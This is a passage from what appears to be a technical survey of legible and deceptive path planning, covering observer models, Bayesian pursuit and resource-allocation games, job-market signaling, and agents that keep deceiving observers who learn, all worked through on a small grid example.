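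The tests of predictability exposed a flaw in the reward. When the agent was rewarded only for letting the observer predict its next action, it found a place where it could keep choosing "down" forever. The observer predicted this correctly every time, even though it was wrong about where the agent was. Adding a small penalty for each move made the agent head for its goal.

*Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation* (Taylor, 2024) describes an online study with 300 participants that tested "observer-aware legibility", in which the robot makes its revealing movements where a particular observer can see them. This especially helped observers with a poor view, who could better understand the robot's path before the robot arrived.

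Taylor also questions the usual advice to be legible as early as possible. In a second study, 32 people, sometimes while doing another task, watched a real robot move between six goals. If the robot had to pass through an ambiguous area early on, people were confident of its goal for longer when it made its revealing movements later. A planner that scores routes mainly on their first steps could therefore choose the wrong route in such places.

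### Choosing what the observations give away

An agent can also control what the observer learns by changing the order of its actions. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a port whose observer can tell that someone has loaded a crate, but not which one. Because the observer knows what was in the port at the start, it can work out which crate has gone if the port loads a red crate and then takes in new cargo, but not if the new cargo comes first. The two plans contain the same actions and have the same total action cost.

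Kulkarni and colleagues call planning for an observer with a partial view controlled observability planning. Several combinations of action and resulting state can produce the same observation, so the observer keeps a list of all the states that fit the observations so far. The observer doesn't assign probabilities, so a goal is either possible or ruled out. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k goals are still possible at the end, and j-legible if at most j are. The same search program finds both kinds of plan, but uses a different stopping test and a different estimate of the remaining distance for each.

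In this framework, the observer receives the observations only after the plan has ended, so the framework measures how much the whole plan reveals rather than how soon. On the grid with row 3 visible, suppose the agent crosses in column 4 after 3 steps and finishes 7 steps later. Both L and R are 7 steps from that cell, so the plan is 2-ambiguous. If the agent crosses in column 3 after 4 steps and finishes 6 steps later, it must be at L, because R is 8 steps away. The filtering observer gave L a probability of only 0.88 at the crossing, but the number of unobserved steps afterwards removes the remaining doubt.

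The program needs to stay secure against an adversary who has a copy of it, so it picks a group of k goals that includes the true one, chooses one of them at random, and plans as if that were the real goal. This gives a sequence of observations that fits all k goals. The program then looks for a plan that produces the same sequence but reaches the true goal. Kulkarni and colleagues show that even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal from the observations, though one who already has reason to think some of the goals more likely can do better.

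Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This is consistent with the PSPACE result because Kulkarni and colleagues describe the world by a list of facts, and a short list can represent an enormous number of states. They also set no limit on the length of the plan.

They tested the program on 50 problems in each of three standard planning domains, with five candidate goals. The observer saw the type of each action, such as "load truck", but not the objects involved. Plans that left at least three goals possible, and plans that left at most two, were on average 15% to 29% longer than the shortest plans. These longer plans took an average of between two and a half and just over four minutes to compute, compared with less than ten seconds for the shortest plans. The averages exclude 25 of the 150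 problems because the program ran out of time on them.

### Friends and opponents

Different observers may see different parts of the same route, which lets an agent inform one observer but not another. Suppose a friend sees row 1 of the grid and an opponent sees row 5. If the agent crosses row 1 in column 3 and then row 5 in column 4, the friend gives L a probability of 0.88, while the opponent gives it only 0.5. This route takes 12 steps instead of 10 because the agent has to step left, climb, step back to the right and later turn left again to reach L.

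No 10-step route can do this. A shortest route to L never goes right, so an agent that has informed the friend by moving left will still be on the left when the opponent sees it. Each further column adds another 2 steps. With 14 steps, the agent could raise the probability the friend assigns to L to 0.98 by crossing row 1 in column 2, or lower the opponent's to 0.12 by crossing row 5 in column 5. All this assumes the two observers don't talk to each other.

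DUBIOUS, a planner by Yammanuru and colleagues, handles this kind of problem for a robot moving freely across a flat area. Each observer has a fixed region of view and a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The planner computes the legibility score separately for the part of the route that each observer can see, then weights it by that observer's motive. For hostile observers, the user chooses whether the planner raises the probability of a false goal (the decoy strategy) or penalizes routes that enter their regions (the avoidance strategy).

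DUBIOUS starts with a straight line to the goal, then repeatedly tries random variations of the path and shifts it towards the better ones. The table gives the legibility of the resulting routes for each observer. A good route scores high for the friend and low for the opponent.

| Scene | Route | Friend | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend only | Straight line | 0.44 | – |
| Friend only | Most legible if seen in full | 0.33 | – |
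| Friend only | DUBIOUS | 0.45 | – |
| Opponent only | Straight line | – | 0.44 |
| Opponent only | DUBIOUS, decoy | – | 0.27 |
| Opponent only | DUBIOUS, avoidance | – | 0 |
| Views partly overlap | Straight line | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Views partly overlap | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Views partly overlap | DUBIOUS, avoidance | 0.54 | 0 |
| Friend (+1) inside the view of a weak opponent (−0.25) | Straight line | 0.43 | 0.44 |
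| Friend (+1) inside the view of a weak opponent (−0.25) | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Opponent (−1) inside the view of a weak friend (+0.25) | Straight line | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Opponent (−1) inside the view of a weak friend (+0.25) | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With a single friendly observer, the route most legible to someone who saw all of it did worse than a straight line, because it swung out of the friend's view. DUBIOUS was only slightly better than the straight line. It did much better when the friend and the opponent had partly separate views. When one view lay entirely inside the other, DUBIOUS could mislead the opponent only by making the route less clear to the friend.

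The zeros for avoidance exaggerate its success, because Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an observer who never sees the robot gives the true goal a probability of zero. Such an observer would actually keep its prior, which would be 0.5 for each goal on the grid. Unlike avoidance, a good decoy can make the observer confident of the wrong goal. When the goals lay in opposite directions, for example, the decoy route made the observer almost certain of the false goal for part of the journey.

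The tests used a few hand-made scenes with no obstacles and no human observers, and the planner knew exactly what each observer could see. The paths became more extreme the longer the program ran, like the bulge in Dragan and Srinivasa's arm movements. These results show that the approach can work in simple cases, but they are too few to establish when to choose a decoy and when to stay out of sight.

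### Designing the routes and the observer together

If the same organisation controls the agents and informs the observer, the observer doesn't need to reason about probabilities. *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2024) considers a warehouse where robots enter at one point and travel to several destinations. A supervisor with other work to do looks up occasionally and needs to know where a particular robot is going, perhaps because it has broken down and another must replace it.

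Their program plans one fixed route to each destination and gives the supervisor a table that matches short sequences of observations to destinations. It tries to minimise the "legibility delay", the number of consecutive moves after which the supervisor can always identify the destination, no matter when they start watching. Moves the supervisor can't see count towards the delay.

On the fully visible grid, the agents could go left first to L and right first to R. The two routes have no move in common, so the first move reveals the destination and the delay is 1. Now suppose the supervisor sees only moves that end in row 3. The first 6 moves on each of these routes are then out of sight, and the delay rises to 7. If the agents instead climb column 4 to row 3, follow that row to the left or right edge and then climb again, the delay is 4. It can't be lower, because the last 3 moves to either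 destination are always out of sight. All these routes take 10 steps.

Bernardini and colleagues find such routes by treating the problem as one of flow through a network of pipes. For a delay of 1, no two routes may share a move, and every move must be visible. The program removes the invisible moves, lets each remaining move carry at most one unit of flow, and connects all the destinations to one drain. Suitable routes exist exactly when the network can carry one unit from the entrance through each destination to the drain. A standard algorithm can check this quickly.

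For longer delays, the program builds a new network from sequences of moves, merges the sequences that look the same to the supervisor, and applies the same test. It tries delays of 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one that works. By giving each move a weight, it can also find the lowest-weight set of routes for a given delay, or the shortest delay within a given weight limit.

The method works only if the robots keep to their routes and the supervisor has the table or enough experience to learn it. The supervisor can then be certain of the answer without assuming anything about how rational the robots are.

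Bernardini and colleagues tested the program on 30-by-30 grids with two to eight destinations. They turned 10% to 30% of the cells into obstacles and made 30% to 90% of the moves visible, with 300 problems for each combination. The average delay was 4 or less in most cases, including grids with eight destinations, 20% obstacles and only 30% of the moves visible. When fewer moves were visible, short delays required longer routes because the robots had to go out of their way to be seen. With 30% obstacles and 30% visibility, finding the minimum delay took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as in the other tests.

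## Planning against an observer who expects deception

Deceptive routes work on a naive observer because it assumes the agent isn't choosing its steps to mislead. On the grid, for example, an agent bound for L can keep the observer's probability for L at 0.12 by stepping one column right before it climbs.

Suppose the observer then learns that agents bound for L always take this route, while agents bound for R choose at random among their 210 shortest routes. Of these, 84 begin with a step right, so the decoy step right now raises the probability of L from 0.5 to 0.71. Only one of those 84 continues straight up column 5 to the top row, so when the agent gets there, the observer is 99.5% sure that it is going to L, although it has not yet stepped left.

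The agent could switch to another route, but an observer who expected the switch would reinterpret the new route as well. Most planners of deceptive routes avoid this problem by fixing the observer model in advance. Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *The Eater and the Mover Game*, object that the observer in such work often does not know that deception is possible. A strategic observer allows for the agent's incentive to mislead, so the agent's behaviour and the observer's response have to be worked out together, which is a problem for game theory.

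### Games with a hidden goal

A Bayesian game models players who make decisions while at least one of them has private information, called a type. On the grid, the agent's type is its goal, L or R. The type is drawn at random using prior probabilities that both players know, and only the agent learns the result. The agent's strategy has to cover both types, because the observer doesn't know which one it faces. The strategy can also include random choices, such as moving up first with probability 2/3.

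In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better on average by changing only its own strategy. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds two conditions for games played in steps. Sequential rationality requires that at every point each player's remaining choices are the best available, given that player's beliefs and the other player's strategy. Belief consistency requires that the observer's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule applied to the agent's actual strategy.

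A strategic observer differs from a naive one in belief consistency. Both use Bayes' rule, but the naive observer considers how sensible a step to the right would be for each goal, while the strategic observer considers how often agents with each goal actually take that step. If agents bound for either goal take the same first step equally often, the strategic observer learns nothing from it, even if the step suits one goal better than the other.

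If the observer sees a step that neither type would ever take, Bayes' rule is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium then allows the observer to hold any belief about the agent's type.

### A defender who commits resources

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that travels to one of two goals while a defender tries to protect the one the agent is heading for. After each step, the defender sees where the agent went and commits resources to one of the goals. The amount equals the length of the step, which is 1 unit on the grid, and the defender can't move it later. The game is zero-sum because the defender wants as many units as possible on the true goal and the agent wants as few as possible there.

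If the defender knew that the goal was L, it would guard L after every step. The agent could then only take a shortest route, and L would receive 10 units. Steps don't in themselves count against the agent, so a detour does no harm as long as the defender spends those steps guarding the wrong goal.

The defender's equilibrium rule depends on how close the agent has come to the likelier goal. Suppose the priors are 0.6 for L and 0.4 for R. The defender keeps a record of the agent's closest distance to L so far and guards L with this probability:

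```
P(guard L) = ( closest distance to L before the step
               − closest distance to L after the step ) / length of the step
```

On a road map, if a 2 km road brings the agent 1 km closer to L than it has ever been, the defender guards L with probability one half and otherwise guards R. On the grid, every step has length 1, so the defender guards L whenever a step brings the agent closer to L than ever before. It guards R after any other step, including one that repeats earlier progress toward L.

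Under this rule, all routes to L that avoid R are equally good for an agent bound for L. The new progress on each adds up to 10, the starting distance, so L receives 10 units on average. The agent can do worse if it visits R first, because passing through R reveals its goal. Suppose it climbs column 4, walks to R and then doubles back to L. L has received 6 units when the agent leaves column 4, and it receives another 8 as the agent returns from R.

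An agent bound for R can do better. The defender guards R only during steps that make no new progress towards L, so the agent should get closer to L as long as that doesn't lengthen its route to R. The up-first route does this best. Its first six steps make as much progress towards L as towards R, so the defender spends them all guarding L. The last four steps take the agent away from L, and R receives 4 units.

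### The equilibrium on the grid

In equilibrium, agents with either goal can climb column 4 and turn only at the top. The expected number of units on the true goal is then:

```
0.6 × (6 + 4) + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6
```

The defender's result would be 10 with full information, but it is 7.6 when the goal is hidden. Rostobaya and colleagues define the value of information as the share of the full-information result that the defender loses by not knowing the goal. Here it is (10 − 7.6) / 10, so hiding the goal reduces the defender's result by 24%.

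The defender can't improve on this rule. While the agent is in column 4, the probability of L stays at 0.6, so a unit on L is worth 0.6 on average and a unit on R is worth 0.4. Once the agent turns, the defender knows the goal and guards it. An agent bound for R can't do better against this rule by changing its route, and an agent bound for L faces 10 units whichever route it takes.

The agent bound for L gains nothing from hiding, but it has to go up first often enough to conceal the agent bound for R. If it always went left first, a step up would reveal R, the defender would guard R from the start, and hiding would have no value. With these priors, it needs to go up first at least two thirds of the time. At exactly two thirds, a step up is equally likely to come from either agent (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for L and 0.4 for R), so guarding L is still as good as guarding R.

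This makes more sense for an organisation that sends out many agents than for a single traveller who only ever goes to L. The organisation adopts a rule for every trip before it knows the destination, and it benefits on trips to the less likely one. The gain from hiding the destination shrinks as those trips become rarer, from 30% with equal priors to 6% when the prior of L is 0.9.

The value of hiding also depends on where the agent starts. If it started at (4,3), three rows below the goals, hiding would be worth 17%. If it started at (4,6), on the row between L and R, hiding would be worth nothing, because the first useful step reveals the goal. Rostobaya and colleagues show a similar case, in which the agent can do no better than go directly to its goal.

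The next table compares the equilibrium with other strategies on the grid. Each entry is the expected number of units on the true goal. The naive defender uses the route formula with k = 1 and guards whichever goal looks more likely. The informed defender knows which route each type takes.

| Agents' routes | Equilibrium rule | Naive defender | Informed defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| L left first, R right first | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
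| L one right first, R up first | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Both up first | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

The middle row shows that deception can leave the agent worse off than an honest route if the defender expects it. When the agent first steps one column right, a naive defender puts only 5 units on L, half as many as when the agent takes an honest route. But a defender who knows about the trick guards L from the first step, and the detour gives it 12 steps to do so instead of 10.

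If both types go up first, the defender can get at most 7.6, and if the defender follows the equilibrium rule, it gets at least 7.6 whatever the agent does. An equilibrium strategy therefore limits how badly a player can do, but it may not be the best choice against an opponent who makes mistakes. An agent that knew it faced a naive defender would do much better with the decoy.

### When the agent has to mix its routes

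The grid is a simple case because every step on the best route to R either makes full progress towards L or makes none, and the two kinds of step come in separate blocks. On a map with obstacles, the agent may stop making progress towards the likelier goal, resume and then stop again. Rostobaya and colleagues handle this by finding the best route for the agent with the less likely goal and dividing it into three phases:

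- In Phase I, every step makes full progress towards the likelier goal. The defender always guards that goal, and its belief stays at the prior.
- In Phase II, the defender guards each goal some of the time. This is rational only if it considers them equally likely, so its belief has to be exactly 0.5.
- In Phase III, the agent makes no more progress towards the likelier goal. The defender knows that the agent is heading for the other goal and guards it.

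On the grid, Phase I is the climb up column 4, Phase III is the walk along the top row, and there is no Phase II.

An agent bound for the less likely goal follows the whole route. To give the observer the right beliefs, an agent bound for the more likely goal follows it for a while and then takes a shortest route to its own goal. If the priors are 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with the more likely goal leaves at the end of Phase I with probability 1/3 and at the end of Phase II with probability 2/3. An agent still on the route in Phase II is then equally likely to have either goal, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. An agent still on the route after Phase II must be bound for the less likely goal.

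The proof that the defender can't gain depends on the agent ignoring where the resources go. Because the agent's route is the same either way, the defender's choice after one step has no effect on later steps, and it should guard the goal it thinks more likely. If the goals are equally likely, it may choose either, or choose at random with the exact probabilities in its rule. Ignoring the resources also saves the planner from searching an enormous tree of possible histories. The planner finds one best route against a known rule and then adds the routes that make the rule rational.

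In an example on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and the same priors, the defender put an average of 11.4 units on the true goal at equilibrium. Against the same routes, a defender that used the naive model put an average of 11 there, about 4% fewer. The differences for each goal were much larger. The naive defender put 15 units on the less likely goal when it was the true one, compared with 6 at equilibrium, but only 8.33 on the likelier goal when that was the true one, compared with 15 at equilibrium. Agents fooled it by staying on the shared route through Phase II, which they did on two thirds of trips to the likelier goal.

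Rostobaya and colleagues also generated 200 maps for each of several obstacle densities, on 20-by-20 grids with obstacles in up to 40% of the cells. They compared the equilibrium routes with exaggerated and ambiguous routes designed to fool a naive observer. Against the equilibrium defender, the ambiguous routes did better than the exaggerated ones, but both did worse than the equilibrium routes. This is consistent with the result on the small grid, where going up first is the ambiguous choice.

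On average, obstacles reduced the value of hiding, but they made it vary more from map to map. A wall that forces the routes to both goals through the same corridor gives the agent longer to hide its goal, while a wall that separates the routes early leaves it little chance to do so.

On the map without obstacles, the naive defender did exactly as well as the equilibrium one, but the test used only agents that followed the equilibrium routes and did not try to exploit a naive defender. This therefore doesn't show that a naive model is good enough on open ground. On the small grid, which also has no obstacles, the naive defender matches the equilibrium when both types go up first, but its result falls from 7.6 to 4.6 when the agent bound for L exploits it.

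The method assumes that there are exactly two goals, every move succeeds, the defender sees every move, and both sides know the map and the priors. Shared knowledge of the priors may be the hardest assumption to justify. A defender that wrongly thinks R is the more likely goal would apply its rule to R, and on the grid, an agent heading for L that went up first would then face only 4 units. The method also gives the defender no way to slow the agent down.

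### When the observer can obstruct the agent

A real opponent may block roads as well as watch them. Blocking a road makes the journey harder, but it may also reveal what the observer can do. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies an agent that wants to reach its goal as easily as possible while an adversary makes certain roads harder to travel. The two take turns. The adversary doesn't know the agent's goal, and the agent doesn't know which roads the adversary can attack.

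In one example, the agent's goal is public, but the agent doesn't know which of two types of adversary it faces. The types have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The rarer type could do more immediate damage by making a change to the map that the common type can't make, but this would reveal its type, so it makes the same first change as the common type and waits. The agent takes a route that costs 14 against the common type and 29 against the rarer one, an average of 17. The route it would choose if it knew it faced the rarer type costs 17 against that type but 53 against the common one, an average of 45.8.

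The adversary's type stays hidden, but the agent's belief remains at 0.8 and 0.2 rather than moving towards equal probabilities, which many planners treat as ideal because they maximise uncertainty. The climb up column 4 also leaves the probability of L at 0.6. In both cases, the player with the secret does well because the opponent has to act before learning it, and the opponent's uncertainty matters only because it affects that action. A planner that took extra steps to bring the belief closer to 0.5 might not be able to use the added uncertainty.

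When only the agent has a secret, it randomises between two routes, whichever goal it has. It sometimes takes the route that would suit the other goal and turns off where the routes separate, so the adversary has to decide which roads to attack before it knows the goal. In the 2025 game, by contrast, only the agent with the more likely goal ever needs to randomise.

The most interesting results come from combining the two secrets. The table shows the agent's expected travel cost on the same map.

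| Who has a secret | Agent's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.76 |
| Only the adversary | 20.3 |
| Only the agent | 14.7 |
| Both | 18.41 |

The agent's secret reduces its cost by 22% if the adversary has no secret, but by only 9% if the adversary has one. The adversary's secret raises the agent's cost by 8% on its own and by 25% when the agent also has a secret. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that, in general, if one player's secret is worth more in the game with two secrets than it is alone, the other player's must be worth less. This follows from their definition of the value of information as a percentage of the cost without that secret, so it does not identify in advance which player will benefit.

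They also tested how deceptive the two-secret strategies were in games with one secret. When only the agent had a secret, a strategy designed for that game saved it 4.06 compared with making no attempt to hide the secret, while the strategy from the two-secret game saved only 0.32. An agent that has to allow for the adversary's secret apparently can't do as much to protect its own.

Games like this are hard to solve because the agent could wander forever, which makes the number of possible histories infinite. The program begins with one simple strategy for each side. The agent takes the easiest route, assuming that every road is as hard to travel as the adversary could ever make it, and the adversary leaves the map alone. The program then finds each side's best response, adds the responses to the list of allowed strategies, solves the game restricted to that list, and repeats. It stops when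 neither player could gain more than a chosen small amount by switching strategies. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that it always stops after a finite number of rounds.

All the numbers come from one small, hand-made map with two types on each side. They show that a second secret can nearly cancel the benefit of the first, but not how often that happens on real road networks. The adversary also sees every move the agent makes, and both players know all the priors.

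### When the defender has the secret

The same ideas apply when the defender knows which target matters and the attacker has to find out. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an attacker moves across a map towards one of several possible assets. At each step, the defender adds resources to one asset, and the attacker sees which one. The defender wants resources on the true asset, but putting them there may reveal it to the attacker.

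In one example on a 4-by-4 grid, the attacker initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to Asset 0 being the true asset and 0.8 to Asset 1. The defender puts its first unit on Asset 0 with probability 0.71 if that is the true asset and 0.16 if Asset 1 is, so seeing the unit go to Asset 0 raises the attacker's belief in that asset from 0.2 to 0.53.

The purpose of the 0.53 belief is to leave the attacker with no reason to prefer either asset. Suppose that, once the belief is at 0.53, both types of defender keep adding to Asset 0, so the attacker learns nothing more before it reaches a fork between the two assets. Both ways then have the same expected result, about −9.6 for the defender, and the attacker will often choose the wrong one. To create this belief, the defender had to put some of its first units on a decoy. Pan and colleagues call such deception purposeful, because the defender uses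 it only when it gains more from the misled attacker's later choices than it loses by deceiving.

The defender's expected score is −16.68 at equilibrium and −20.6 if everyone knows the true asset, so the value of information is 19%. The scores are negative because the defender loses 25 points if the attacker reaches the true asset.

Simpler strategies can score equally well until the opponent adapts. Against the equilibrium attacker, a defender that always protects the true asset also scores −16.68, but once the attacker realises that the first unit always reveals the asset, the defender's score drops to −20.6. Similarly, an attacker that always heads for the asset with the higher prior probability does as well as the equilibrium attacker at first, but a defender who knows this can raise its own score to −16.

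Pan and colleagues solve the game by linear programming. The attacker's belief at each step depends on the defender's earlier choices, so the equations contain products of unknowns, which linear programming can't handle. They replace each product with a single unknown, the joint probability that the defender has a given type, that a particular history occurs and that the defender then takes a particular action. The equations then contain only weighted sums. Dividing the joint probabilities by their totals gives the defender's strategy.

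Unlike the method of the 2025 route game, this approach works for more than two candidate assets and for moves that sometimes fail. But the program needs separate unknowns for every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the game. The example lasts at most about ten steps. The game ends when the attacker reaches any asset, so an attacker that chooses wrongly can't try another. This makes decoys more valuable than they would be against an attacker that could keep searching.

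### Observers who learn from past trips

In an equilibrium, the observer already knows the agent's strategy, but a real observer may start with a naive model and correct it as evidence comes in. Suppose that half of all trips on the grid go to L and that those agents always step right first, while agents bound for R always climb column 4. The observer starts with the softmax probabilities for the first step (k = 1), gives them as much weight as ten past trips to each goal, and then counts what agents do. A step right gives L a probability of 0.12 at the start, 0.55 after five trips to each goal, and 0.82 after twenty to each.

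If agents go up first whichever goal they have, their first six steps will not help the observer tell the goals apart, even after years of watching. The observer can learn only how often agents go to each destination. A route shared by agents with every goal therefore keeps working as the observer learns, unlike a route that depends on an error in the observer's model.

Cao and colleagues tested repeated deception on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network for processing sequences, trained beforehand on shortest routes. On each of 400 trips, it received the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigned a probability to each goal. It was then given the full route and the true goal, and it updated its model. The agent received the observer's probabilities and could update its strategy.

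The simplest way for an agent to adapt is to adjust its route after each trip to make the observer's last prediction less accurate. But the observer has also changed by the next trip, so the agent is always adapting to an outdated version of it. Cao and colleagues' method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a slower kind of learning. After every two trips, it adjusts the strategy from which the agent starts adapting, based on how well the agent did after adapting on those trips. It aims to find a starting strategy that stays deceptive as the observer improves.

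Throughout the 400 trips, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's true goal than to that of any other agent. The observer became steadily better at recognising the other agents' goals, and by the final trip it identified them early in the route. These agents included an honest agent, the ambiguity model, Lewis and Miller's improved version of that model, and a simple adaptive agent that only reacted to the last prediction. The new method's routes were slightly longer and kept changing, while the simple adaptive agent's routes stayed close to one pattern.

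The researchers then added pirates like the one in Lewis and Miller's tests. The agents became easier to catch as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for Deceptive Meta Planning. Its advantage depended on how often it made the slower adjustment. It performed about as badly as the simple adaptive agent when it did so after every trip, and it responded late to changes in the observer when it waited too long.

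These results are good evidence that a deceptive route can stop working over time, but weaker evidence that Cao and colleagues' method works by anticipating how the observer will learn. Their mathematical argument for this relies on a term that describes how the agent's route changes the observer's next model, but the program they tested used a simplified update without the second-order terms. The routes may have stayed deceptive mainly because they kept changing, which would make it harder for any observer to learn a pattern.

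The description of the tests also leaves unclear whether the true goal changed from trip to trip or stayed the same for all 400. If it stayed the same, the observer could have learned to name it without looking at the route. In addition, the agent received the observer's exact probabilities after every trip, whereas a cash truck's crew might find out that robbers had waited at the wrong bank, but not how confident the robbers had been.

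## When displayed behaviour reveals the real preference

In the route game of Rostobaya and colleagues, agents gain by hiding their goals. In other situations, every agent wants the observer to believe the same thing. For example, all job applicants want to look capable, whether or not they are. An observer can still learn from what such agents do if a pretender would lose more by putting on the display than they would gain by being believed. The display must also be worthwhile for the agents it truthfully describes, or they won't make it.

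### What makes a display credible

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out this condition for employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

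A less productive worker who gets the required education, y*, ends up with 2 − y* instead of 1, and so is worse off if y* is above 1. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − y*/2 instead of 1, and so is better off if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

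*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines the possible outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, agents of different types send different signals, so the observer learns each agent's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the observer keeps its prior belief. An equilibrium can also be partly pooling. For example, if some less productive workers get the same education as more productive ones, that education is good evidence of productivity but not proof.

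Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices such as age, which they can't. An agent's route is a signal. If someone else chose the agent's starting cell, that cell is an index, so the observer doesn't need to worry that the agent is faking it.

### The calculation on the grid

Suppose every agent gains V if the observer takes it for an R-seeker (an agent bound for R) when it first reaches row 5. V is measured in steps, so an agent with V = 5 would walk up to 5 extra steps to be taken for an R-seeker. An R-seeker can reach row 5 in any column from 4 to 8 and still finish in 10 steps. An L-seeker that goes to the right has to walk back to reach L.

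| Column where the agent reaches row 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps for an R-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra steps for an L-seeker | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If V is 5, reaching column 7 is credible evidence of R. An L-seeker would take 6 extra steps to gain 5, while an R-seeker takes none, so the two types separate without any extra steps. A naive observer with k = 1 would be 88% sure of R in column 5 and 98% sure in column 6. But an L-seeker could reach those columns with 2 or 4 extra steps, which is less than the 5 it would gain, so a strategic observer should wait for stronger evidence.

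If V is 10, even column 8 isn't enough to identify an R-seeker, because an L-seeker can get there for 8 extra steps. An R-seeker can still prove its preference by wasting steps, for instance by stepping down and back up in column 8 before it enters row 5. If it wastes 2 steps, an L-seeker copying it would take 10 extra steps in total and be indifferent. If it wastes 4, the L-seeker would take 12, so copying is no longer worthwhile. The R-seeker then walks 14 steps instead of 10, but gains 10.

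The 4 steps are wasted, since an observer who already knew the goal wouldn't need them. According to Sobel, such waste is normal in the standard model, where every type except the lowest has to signal more than it would if the observer knew its type.

The observer's expectations can increase the waste. If the observer trusted only agents that wasted 8 steps, R-seekers would still find this worthwhile, and L-seekers wouldn't copy them. The observer would see that every agent it trusted went to R, and it would have no evidence that 4 steps were enough. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming. In his example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 can persist in this way, although a higher one only makes the productive workers worse off.

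### When separation fails

Now suppose the observer decides after 9 steps, just enough to reach row 5 in column 8. R-seekers then have no steps to waste, so if V is 10, they can't stop L-seekers from copying them.

The result can be partly pooling. Suppose that L and R have equal priors and that the benefit is proportional to the observer's confidence in R, so a posterior of 0.8 is worth 8. If no L-seekers went to column 8, an L-seeker who did would gain 10 and lose 8, so some would go. If they all went, the posterior would be 0.5, and each would gain 5 and lose 8. The gain equals the loss when a quarter of L-seekers go to column 8, because the posterior of R there is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, which is worth 8.

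A limit on the whole journey has the opposite effect. If every agent must reach its goal within 14 steps, an L-seeker can't go beyond column 6 and still arrive on time. An R-seeker can then prove that it is one by entering column 7, which takes no extra steps, however large V is.

Agents can pool even where separating would require no extra travel. Suppose V is 5 and all agents climb column 4. The observer's posterior then stays at 0.5, and each agent gains 2.5. If the observer would assume that an agent in any other column is an L-seeker, no agent has a reason to leave column 4. The observer can't use Bayes' rule to correct this belief, because no agent goes to the other columns.

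The belief is hard to defend, though, because an L-seeker would lose by going to column 7 even if the observer then took it for an R-seeker. Under the intuitive criterion, one of several rules Sobel describes for choosing among equilibria, the observer gives no weight to types that could never gain by sending an unexpected signal. The observer must then take an agent in column 7 for an R-seeker, which gives R-seekers a reason to go there.

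But weak evidence can also satisfy this criterion. An L-seeker that gains 2.5 in column 4 would get at most 5 − 4 = 1 by moving to column 6, so column 6 counts as proof of R too. Once all the R-seekers have moved there, however, an L-seeker that stays in column 4 is identified and gains nothing, so it would gain 1 by following them.

### What else helps or defeats the observer

An observer who can withhold the benefit until the journey ends doesn't need to interpret the route. An L-seeker can visit R, but it can't end its journey there and still reach L. This resembles what Sobel calls verifiable information, where each type has a signal that no other type can send.

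A payment on arrival can make the agent's preference harder to read. Suppose the observer pays 10 to any agent that ends at R. An agent whose preference for L is worth 6 steps will now go to R. Its arrival shows only that the payment outweighed its preference for L. The observer could learn more by changing the payment. If the agent goes to L when R pays 5 and to R when R pays 7, its preference for L is worth between 5 and 7.

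Repeated choices help reveal an agent's real preference if the agent gains the benefit V only once. Suppose V = 10 and the observer believes an agent only after two trips through column 7. An L-seeker would lose 6 on each trip, or 12 in total, which is more than the 10 it would gain, while an R-seeker would lose nothing. Repetition doesn't help if the agent gains 10 on every trip, because an L-seeker then gains more than it loses each time it pretends.

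The observer also has to know roughly how much the agent gains from being believed (V). An observer who thinks V is 5 will trust anyone in column 7, but if V is really 10, every L-seeker can profitably go there.

The prior doesn't matter if the types separate completely, but it does if some L-seekers copy R-seekers. Suppose a quarter of L-seekers go to column 8, as in the partly pooling case, but only 20% of agents are R-seekers. An observer who assumes equal priors will be 80% sure that an agent in column 8 is bound for R, although the correct figure is 50%.

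Poor planning can have the same effect as pretence. Suppose nobody is pretending, but 5% of L-seekers wander into column 7 by mistake. If only 5% of agents are R-seekers and they all use that column, the probability that an agent there is an R-seeker is 0.51. Removing the benefit of pretending could help tell pretenders from poor planners. A pretender should then go straight to L, while a poor planner should wander as much as before.

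### Why steady goal-seeking gives intent away

An agent that plans well may reveal its goal, because its efficient movements are easy to interpret. Engineers usually design a vehicle's controller to be stable, so that the vehicle keeps approaching its target even when wind or rough ground pushes it off course. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* that these repeated corrections towards the same place make the target easier to infer.

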